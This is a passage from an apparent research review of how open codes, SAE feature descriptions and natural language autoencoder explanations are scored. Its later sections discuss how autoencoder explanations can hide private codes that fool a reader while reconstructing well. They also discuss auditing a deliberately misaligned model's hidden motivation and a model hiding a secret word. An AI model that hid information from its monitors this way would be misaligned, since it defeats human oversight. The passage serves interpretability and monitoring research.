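The model's codes compared well with the people's. The experts chose the model's codes 58 times out of 95, or 61%, but most of that lead came from one expert, who chose them in 20 of 23 cases. The other three together chose them in 38 of 72, or 53%. A majority preferred the model's codes for 12 segments and the people's for six, and the experts split evenly on the other six.

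Martinez Montes and colleagues suspect that polish explains part of the preference. The model's labels were concise and uniform, while the human ones were often longer and sometimes redundant, even where they showed a better grasp of context. In a second round, the experts scored the model's codes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria. The average was highest for explaining why it had chosen a passage (3.21) and lowest for balancing surface and underlying meaning (2.59). At least one expert warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was. The model also had an advantage because its prompt included the marking scheme's description of excellent work.

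A smaller comparison shows why closeness to a reference label is a poor substitute for such judgements. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025), three experts and six small language models each coded 15 sentences. The experts then rated one another's codes, the models' codes and a reference label that an earlier group had agreed on. For a sentence about asking a voice assistant for the weather, the reference was "weather" and the models wrote labels such as "weather forecast", while the experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command". The experts' codes were often further from the reference than the models' codes, yet the experts often rated them higher. People did best on difficult sentences and the models on easy ones. The details are uncertain, with so few sentences and an alpha of only 0.2, but a similarity score would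 clearly have favoured "weather forecast" over "voice command", and a study of how people use voice assistants might need "voice command".

### Naming a group, then applying the name

*ProxAnn*, by Alexander Hoyle and three co-authors, avoids the reference list altogether. Its premise is that a good category is one that a reader can name and then apply to texts they haven't seen. The method was designed for topic models and other programs that sort documents into groups, and it has three steps:

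1. The annotator reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one group and writes a name for it.
2. The annotator sees seven more documents, one at a time, and rates how well each fits the name, from 1 to 5. The program's scores for these documents range from high to low, and one further document should have almost nothing to do with the group.
3. The annotator ranks the seven documents by how well they represent the category.

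The researchers then use Kendall's tau to compare the annotator's ratings and ranking with the program's own scores. Tau is the share of document pairs that the two orderings rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways, so it ranges from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a program orders four hospital documents A, B, C, D, and an annotator who has named the group "surgery" ranks them A, C, B, D. They agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

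A vague name helps little, because an annotator who called the group "medicine" might give all the hospital documents a 5, and the ratings would not distinguish the central ones from the marginal ones. Annotators' names for the group also don't need to be similar, since the calculation uses only the ratings and rankings.

Hoyle and his co-authors applied the method to Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills. For each collection, they tested eight topics from each of three programs: BERTopic, LDA and a neural topic model. They recruited at least four people per topic through Prolific and removed those who failed checks, for example by ranking an irrelevant review of kitchen sponges too highly.

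Low agreement between annotators could mean that a topic is incoherent or that the task itself is unclear. To separate the two explanations, the researchers first tried the task on six reference groups built from Wikipedia's own categories, which any reader should find coherent. The table gives the average alpha:

| Groups of documents | Fit ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Reference groups | 0.80 | 0.86 |
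| Wikipedia, LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Wikipedia, neural topic model | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Wikipedia, BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Bills, LDA | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Bills, neural topic model | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Bills, BERTopic | 0.32 | 0.34 |

People can do the task consistently when the group is well formed, with far higher alphas than most studies report for rating stories or applying short codebooks. The researchers conclude that low agreement elsewhere probably reflects a poor topic. That is convincing for Wikipedia, but they had no reference groups for the bills, where unfamiliar legal language could also have made the annotators disagree.

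On Wikipedia, the annotators' judgements were closest to LDA's assignments and furthest from BERTopic's, and some BERTopic topics had a negative tau. Ranking the topics by these human results and by NPMI, the automatic coherence score for word lists, gave correlations between −0.18 and 0.01. NPMI was therefore not useful for predicting whether people would agree with a program about which documents belonged together.

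The researchers also gave the three steps to language models, splitting the ranking into comparisons of two documents at a time. The models' results ranked the topics more like people did, but the best correlations were only about 0.5 for Wikipedia and 0.3 for the bills. A single person's results correlated with the other people's at 0.34 to 0.41 for Wikipedia and 0.09 to 0.18 for the bills, so the models were often at least as good a guide as one more annotator.

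Those annotators were crowdworkers with no research question of their own. They could say whether a document fitted "labour laws", but not whether "labour laws" was a useful category for a particular study. "Healthcare" and "medical research" might both be reasonable names for one group of bills, but a political scientist would draw very different conclusions from each. The method also simulates only one annotator at a time. According to the paper that introduced it, disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a bad topic, and one simulated annotator cannot provide that evidence.

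### Can a model replace one annotator?

Hoyle and his co-authors used a statistical test from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) to decide whether the language models were good enough. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model's annotations or that person's are closer to those of the remaining annotators.

Suppose three people rate how well a document fits its category as 2, 4 and 5, and the model rates it 4. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether that person or the model is closer to the other two ratings. The model is closer than the person who gave a 2 and the person who gave a 5, and it ties with the person who gave a 4. The test repeats this over many documents and gives the model a small allowance because it is cheaper. If the model does significantly better than at least half of the annotators, the researcher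 may use it in place of one.

For single documents, the larger models generally passed. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a probability of 0.56 to 0.71 of being at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator. The results were weaker for whole topics, especially on Wikipedia, where people already agreed well. Because each person had judged only seven documents, the researchers had to compare the models with artificial annotators, made by combining several people's answers, rather than with real individuals.

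The original test requires the same people to label everything, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. By default, alpha may fall by at most

0.1 × (1 − α)

If the people's alpha is 0.60, the mixed group must reach at least 0.56, with enough certainty to rule out a lucky sample.

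They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Results depended heavily on the task, with every model passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a set about persuasion. One collection of images had known correct labels, so they could use it to check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

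Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test, like any check against human labels, cannot detect a bias that people and the model share. The test also becomes uninformative when people barely agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha was below that level in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, and Parfenova's experts only just reached it.

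Neither test works directly on open codes, because both need answers from a common list or scale. *ProxAnn* creates a common scale by turning the name an annotator invents into ratings from 1 to 5.

### Readings that need not be reproducible

Many qualitative researchers would object to scoring codes at all. They reject the view in *LLM-in-the-loop* (2023) that higher agreement between coders suggests a clear codebook that captures the meaning of the data. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed the influential method of reflexive thematic analysis, argue that a researcher's subjectivity is a resource for the analysis rather than a threat to it. What a researcher notices depends on their theories, training and experience. A nurse and an economist might read the clinic interview very differently, and both readings could be good. Even if a second nurse coded the interview differently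 from the first, that wouldn't be evidence against the first nurse's codes.

On this view, recall measures conformity to one earlier reading, and a high alpha may mean only that the coders kept to obvious readings. Parfenova and colleagues, who calculated alpha for their own experts, concede that it suits interpretive coding poorly. Martinez Montes and colleagues add that language models can suggest patterns and alternative readings but do not make meaning as a reflective researcher does, so a person should treat the models' output as material to interpret.

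The objection is persuasive when the aim is to produce one illuminating reading, but less so once a researcher starts to count. "A third of patients cut back on medicine because of its cost" is a claim about the patients, so it should not depend on who did the coding. The first researcher may arrive at the code in a way nobody else would have, but other people must then be able to apply it. *ProxAnn* allows for both, because annotators choose their own names for the codes and the researchers compare only how the annotators apply them.

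Even a personal reading must be supported by the text. A critic can ask which words support the code "fear of needles" without having come up with it independently. In their 2026 study, Yi and colleagues make this easier by recording every step from quotation to code to theme. Interpretive researchers also have their own standards. Martinez Montes and colleagues built their marking scheme from Braun and Clarke's criteria, such as clear meaning and support in the data, none of which requires two people to produce the same codes. In peer debriefing, which Lin and colleagues imitated with their three perspectives, colleagues can challenge a reading without expecting to share it.

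Agreement can still be useful as a diagnostic. The 2025 review by Yi and colleagues recommends using alpha to find vague definitions and unclear boundaries between codes. The coders can then rewrite the definitions or keep their different readings separate.

For studies of how readers differ, Omar and colleagues suggest two changes to their test. If researchers know which group each annotator belongs to, such as nurses or economists, they can run the test separately within each group. Otherwise, they can require that the model neither raise nor lower agreement by more than the allowance, so that a model that makes the labels too uniform also fails.

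## Scoring explanations of a model's internal features

Describing what happens inside a language model is a kind of open coding, since someone reads a group of texts and names what they share, but here the researcher also has exact measurements. At each position in a text, every layer of the model computes an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use. A feature is a unit or direction within those numbers that is active on some inputs and not on others. Researchers can record how strongly a feature is active on every word and test a description of the feature against those measurements.

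The simplest features are neurons, the individual units of the network. Neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers instead use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. One SAE can produce millions of features, far too many for people to describe.

### From passages to a description

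Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) described the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran a model on ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed a second model 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and had it write a brief description.

The passages given to the second model affect the description it writes. One feature was most active on the word "buffer". When the second model received only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, it described buffers that separate or protect things. When it received passages of every strength, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and this description predicted the feature's activity better. For another feature, the wider sample made the description worse. The strongest passages were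 clearly about food and leftovers, but from the mixed passages the model produced only a vague description involving prepositions and articles.

### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the first widely used score. GPT-4 described about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, then used each description to predict how active the neuron would be on every token of a set of texts, a step called simulation. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

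Suppose a neuron has the true strengths below on a five-word sentence, and two descriptions lead to different predictions:

| | She | missed | the | night | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Prediction from "public transport" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Prediction from "things going wrong" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row has an average of 2. The true strengths differ from it by −2, −2, −2, 0 and 6, and the first set of predictions by −2, −2, −2, −2 and 8. The correlation multiplies these differences word by word, adds the products, and divides by a measure of how much each row varies:

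r = (4 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 48) / √(48 × 80) ≈ 0.97

For "things going wrong", the same calculation gives (4 − 16 + 4 + 0 − 12) / √(48 × 80) ≈ −0.32. Halving all the predictions would change neither score, because correlation does not depend on their scale.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less, with yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads the description and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the description. For example, if the description is "public transport", the scorer should accept the sentence above with "bus" marked and reject an unrelated sentence with random words marked.

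Balanced accuracy is a common way to score the answers. It averages the share of active items that the scorer accepts and the share of inactive items that it rejects. A scorer that accepts 18 of 20 active items and rejects 3 of 5 inactive ones gets (0.90 + 0.60)/2 = 0.75. A scorer that accepts every item gets 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring explanations of 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

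Detection does not test whether a description picks out the right word in a passage. If a feature is active on "night" in "night bus", the description "buses" may still identify the right passages. Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that names the right kind of word but not when the feature responds to it. One feature was active on certain uses of "is", and its description mentioned verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because linking verbs also occur in many passages where the feature is inactive.

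A description can also score high on fuzzing while leaving it unclear exactly which tokens are active. A description of web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the scorer only had to tell marked addresses from marked ordinary text. But it scored 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer had to predict which parts of an address would be active.

The inactive passages are usually a random sample, which makes both tests easier. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random passage rarely resembles an active one. The description "public transport" would separate bus passages from recipes even if the feature responded only to cancelled buses. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about one token in 10,000. A random test set may contain neither, so it cannot test any description of the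 feature.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The top rating was for descriptions that accounted for the active tokens. Fuzzing tests something close to this, so its higher correlation is unsurprising.

### High-scoring descriptions under stricter tests

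In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's best neuron descriptions. They sampled these from the roughly 1,700, out of 300,000, that had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them.

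On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the examples its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the examples that activated the neuron. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within this high-scoring group, simulation scores had almost no correlation with results on the stricter test (−0.1).

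The original test used only ten texts per neuron, five of the strongest and five random ones. Huang and colleagues show how a bad description can pass it. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The test will therefore almost always miss the mistake, even though half of the description is wrong. Deliberately including "2001" in the test will catch it.

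Some of the failures may come from vague wording. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella. Human coders have the same trouble with a codebook that lacks exclusion rules. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their tests and suggest a formal notation, such as a programming language, might suit descriptions better than English.

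### What triggers a feature and what it does

Even a perfect account of when a feature is active may not describe its effect on the model's output. Later layers may make little use of the feature, or use it in a way that is hard to predict from the inputs that activate it.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons affect the model's output as their descriptions imply by swapping the neurons' strengths between inputs. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They reran this prompt but gave chosen neurons the strengths those neurons had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer "2001". On most tasks of this kind, choosing neurons by the scores of their descriptions worked no better than choosing them at random. Neurons whose strength closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect, so some neurons did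 carry the information, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. The researchers found no individual neuron that could change the answer on its own, which suggests that neurons may be the wrong units to describe.

SAE features can have the same mismatch. Paulo and colleagues found one in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. It is active where such a word is likely to come next, and those places have no simple description. To score descriptions of effects, they have the model write once normally and once with the feature strengthened, then measure how much more probable the description becomes to a second model that has read the altered text:

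S = average of [ln P(description | altered text) − ln P(description | normal text)]

If the probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the gain is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. Researchers have to compare features at the same degree of interference, because strong enough interference makes any model repeat itself, and repetition is easy to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly higher on this test, so a low fuzzing score can mean that a feature is easier to describe by its effect.

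He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report separate scores for triggers and effects in *SAEExplainer*. They compared their describing model with descriptions that GPT-5 had written for Neuronpedia, a public website about features. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, GPT-5's descriptions scored higher on triggers (86.3 against 84.3) but lower on effects (64.0 against 72.3). Which model's descriptions are better therefore depends on whether the user wants to recognise a feature or use it to control the model.

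To train their describer, they had another model write texts from each candidate description and rewarded descriptions whose texts activated the feature. A description therefore gets no reward for merely sounding right. But the reward depends only on the text that activates the feature most strongly, so a description of one narrow trigger could score higher than a fuller one.

### Settings that change the score

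A score also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four of these choices: the collection of texts, the random choice of active passages, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of each description. They compared the effects of these choices with the effect of switching between three types of SAE.

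Together, the settings accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, on every metric and in both models. For simulation on the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The type of SAE accounted for its largest share, 11%, in detection on the larger Apertus-8B, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%.

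The researchers measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature)

A value of 1 means that each feature keeps its score when the setting changes. A value near 0 means that a feature's score under one setting tells us almost nothing about its score under another. Each cell gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus:

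| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Describing model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Fuzzing, which matched human ratings best in the earlier study, was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Under simulation and detection, the top ten features for one random set of passages overlapped with the top ten for another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

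Some of this variation is legitimate, since a feature for program code should look different on Wikipedia. Such differences in subject matter cannot easily explain why scores also changed between two general collections of web text. The study used only one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and its estimates of variation are approximate.

The results cast more doubt on picking out individual features than on comparing averages. Random errors in single features partly cancel out when scores are averaged over a few hundred features, and Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four collections. Average simulation scores varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several random choices of passages and reporting how closely the scores and the top features agree.

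An average can also mislead because it usually counts every feature equally. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs, each with thousands of features, and found that an SAE's ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of all its activity on an input. The features that contributed most tended to be the least interpretable, so an equal-weight average makes the model's computation look easier to understand than it is.

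### A rule that counts marks

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a simple rule could pass these tests without using the description. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. A typical run has 20 passages where the feature is active and five where it is inactive.

The program that prepared the passages gave the answers away through the number of marks:

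1. In an active passage, it marks each token on which the feature reaches at least 30% of its maximum in that passage.
2. To decide how many tokens to mark in the inactive passages, it counts all the active tokens in the active passages, including those too weak to get a mark. It takes the average per passage and rounds up to get a number n.
3. It marks exactly n tokens in every inactive passage.

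Suppose each active passage has four active tokens, but only two reach the 30% threshold. The active passages then have two marks each and the inactive ones have four. Across the stored runs, active passages averaged 1.9 marks and inactive ones averaged 3.6.

Chen's rule answers "no" if a passage has n marks and "yes" otherwise. It makes a mistake only when an active passage also has n marks. In one run, every active passage had one mark and every inactive passage had two, so the rule got all 25 right. Its balanced accuracy across all runs was 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

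The rule had an advantage because Chen supplied it with n, which the program calculates from the feature's true strengths, and a scorer never sees those. Chen therefore tried a second rule that uses only the unlabelled marks in a run. It takes the largest number of marks on any passage as its estimate of n and marks every passage with fewer as "yes". This rule reached 0.905. Because Chen had devised it after seeing the first results, Chen also tested it on 500 other features, where it reached 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs with Gemma features, its lead was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

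Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring program's code. The rebuilt runs matched the stored order of the passages in every case, but nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm which version of the program it used.

Simulation data also contained clues. Neuronpedia had cut its GPT-2 passages around the most active token, so that token was in the exact middle of 91.3% of the active passages. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the true strengths. For 400 of the neurons that Bills and colleagues had scored, predicting each text's true average strength for every token in it gave 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. No scorer could know those averages in advance, but the result shows how much credit a scorer could get for telling strong texts from weak ones without knowing which words matter.

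### Whether the clues affected published results

To test whether the scorers had used the number of marks as a clue, Chen gave the inactive passages the same patterns of marks as the active ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two main stored scorers, changed by only −0.001, so Llama had evidently not been counting marks.

The other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different clue. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Those passages may have been harder to judge, although Llama had little trouble with them.

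To test whether the clue had distorted the ranking of features, Chen compared simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages with scores on new passages cut at random points. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, while the scores on the original passages had a correlation of 0.51 with those of the middle-token rule. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, this was not evidence of distortion, and Chen did not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong.

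However, the test neither confirms nor refutes the published rankings. When Chen planted a position clue, the scores rose but the ranking barely changed, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a ranking that a clue had distorted.

### Two baselines beside every score

Chen proposes that researchers report, beside every score, how well the best rule that ignores the description does on the same test items. Chen also proposes repeating the test with shuffled descriptions, so that the scorer reads a description of some other feature. A score is evidence about a description only if the real description beats the rule and the shuffled one does not. By this standard, the stored fuzzing average of 0.838 is not evidence on its own, since the counting rule reached 0.969.

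On the passages cut at random points, simulation did much better by this standard:

| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, real description | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled description | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real description | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled description | 0.019 |
| Middle token only | 0.003 |
| True average of each passage | 0.166 |

Both models clearly used the descriptions. The last row shows the highest score possible for a prediction that only tells passages apart. Jev scored above it, but the difference did not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

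The rule baseline shows that the items contain a clue, even if the scorer ignored it, while the shuffled-description baseline shows whether the scorer's answers depend on the description, even if the researcher has not thought of every clue. Paulo and colleagues had already included a control similar to the shuffled descriptions. In their tests, real descriptions had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while random descriptions scored 0.51 on both.

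Neither baseline detects vague descriptions. Most features have little in common, so even a vague description of the right feature will usually score better than a description of a different one. A harder control would swap descriptions between similar features. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing difficult test passages from similar features, and cite evidence that many current descriptions cannot be used to tell such features apart.

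Chen also recommends removing the clues where possible, by cutting passages at random points and marking inactive passages the same way as active ones. For simulation, researchers should report separately how well the predictions pick out words within a passage.

### Testing a feature without describing it

An explanation may score low because the feature is incoherent or because the model describing it wrote a poor description. To tell these apart, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test the feature without a description. They adapt the intrusion task previously used on topic models. The evaluator must find the odd one out among five passages, four on which the feature is active to a similar degree and one on which it is not active. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

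The researchers did the task themselves for 56 SAE features of a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They found 65% of the intruders overall and 78% when the passages came from the feature's strongest activation range. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. A version that takes much less compute, because it only calculates how similar the passages are, had a correlation of 0.48.

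This test still needs the checks that Chen proposes. The intruder's marks fall on random words, so an evaluator might recognise it by that scatter rather than by its meaning. In the Neuronpedia data, a rule that accepted any passage whose marks formed one unbroken stretch reached 0.913 on new features.

Paulo and Belrose also question whether every understandable feature has a meaning that fits in a short phrase. A person may recognise what several passages share without being able to name it. But people need words to search for a feature or tell a colleague what it does, and the intrusion test cannot determine which words are right. Two evaluators could find the same intruder among passages about buses even if one thinks the feature responds to vehicles and the other thinks it responds to delays. The test also covers only what activates a feature, and it needs several passages that share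 the feature, so it does not extend to newer methods that describe a single activation in a whole paragraph.

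## Text explanations trained to reconstruct a model's activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation in a few English sentences, and a second model tries to recover the activation from those sentences alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models and released others for open models. The method scores every explanation without a human rater or an LLM judge, but an explanation can score well even if most of its statements are false.

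### From an activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and produces a list of numbers that should match the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

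where h is the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to smaller errors.

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The formula only compares activations, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the explanation is true.

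Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had read the text before each activation and guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. This training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style helped keep the explanations readable.

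### High scores for false text

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that someone who reads an explanation in its ordinary sense will learn the truth. Suppose, for example, that a verbalizer swaps "sister" and "brother" in every explanation, and the reconstructor swaps them back. The reconstructions are as good as before, but a person who reads the explanations will be misled about which relative is meant every time.

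Private codes like this can arise without anyone planning them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, so the facts behind every activation were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor depended on that wording much less but still depended on the true claims.

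Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in the Claude NLAs. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. These tests would expose a code that relied on exact wording or order, but they might not expose one that relied on meaning, because an accurate French translation of "brother" still means "brother".

A false statement can also score well without any code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine an explanation that says the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, replacing the second claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes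 the score only if the new wording changes the reconstruction.

### Evidence that the explanations are informative

The explanations become more informative with training, although the loss does not require it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in five settings where they knew what information the activation should contain. Scores improved for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

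An experiment on rhyme gives stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit, and the model would normally end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme with "mouse" or "house". The explanation therefore contained information that influenced what the model wrote next.

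According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor with an NLA found the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the data that had caused it. Without an NLA, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals.

### Themes, entities and details

One explanation of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. This is a confabulation, a specific claim that the source does not support. To measure how common confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and check each one against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

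Most false claims were still related to the subject. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named a real chronicle that the text did not mention. Anthropic's researchers therefore read explanations for their themes. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because those were more often true.

Repetition is also a useful check for activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle to name a secret word that another model was hiding. Its answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases.

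The reconstructor's error is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim increased the error more, on average, than deleting a false one. That should discourage confabulation, yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Deleting a false but related claim also increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the subject, and that true claims help reconstruction more because they tend to be the most closely related.

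Dingeto's results for the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA fit this reading. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But paraphrasing whole explanations did little damage, while hiding their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mainly on an explanation's gist.

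### An NLA that starts from false descriptions

If the gist is enough, an NLA might reconstruct activations well even when it has learned from false descriptions. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner (2026) that tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one NLA in the usual way. For the other, they asked Claude to replace the initial descriptions with ones that were related to each text but entirely false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

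After the NLAs had been trained with reinforcement learning, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims that each NLA made about 1,000 new texts. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text. They avoid the word "true" because a claim that is false of the text might still describe the model's computation.

| Initial descriptions | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
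|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. The normal NLA also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but far more of its claims were true. A researcher who chose between NLAs by FVE could pick the less truthful one, much as a researcher who chose between topic models by held-out likelihood could pick the one that readers understood less well.

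One of the two explanations Zhang and Turner propose is that a few true fragments may carry most of the information. Even when Claude was writing nonsense, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word strongly affects the activation. *some observations about nla explanations* describes a test on an NLA for Gemma 3 12B, whose explanations usually have three paragraphs, the last about the final token. Removing the last paragraph increased the error much more than removing the other two together. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, and it reached an FVE of 0.67.

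The other possible explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood for texts about crafts and another for texts about music, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood. Both explanations could be right.

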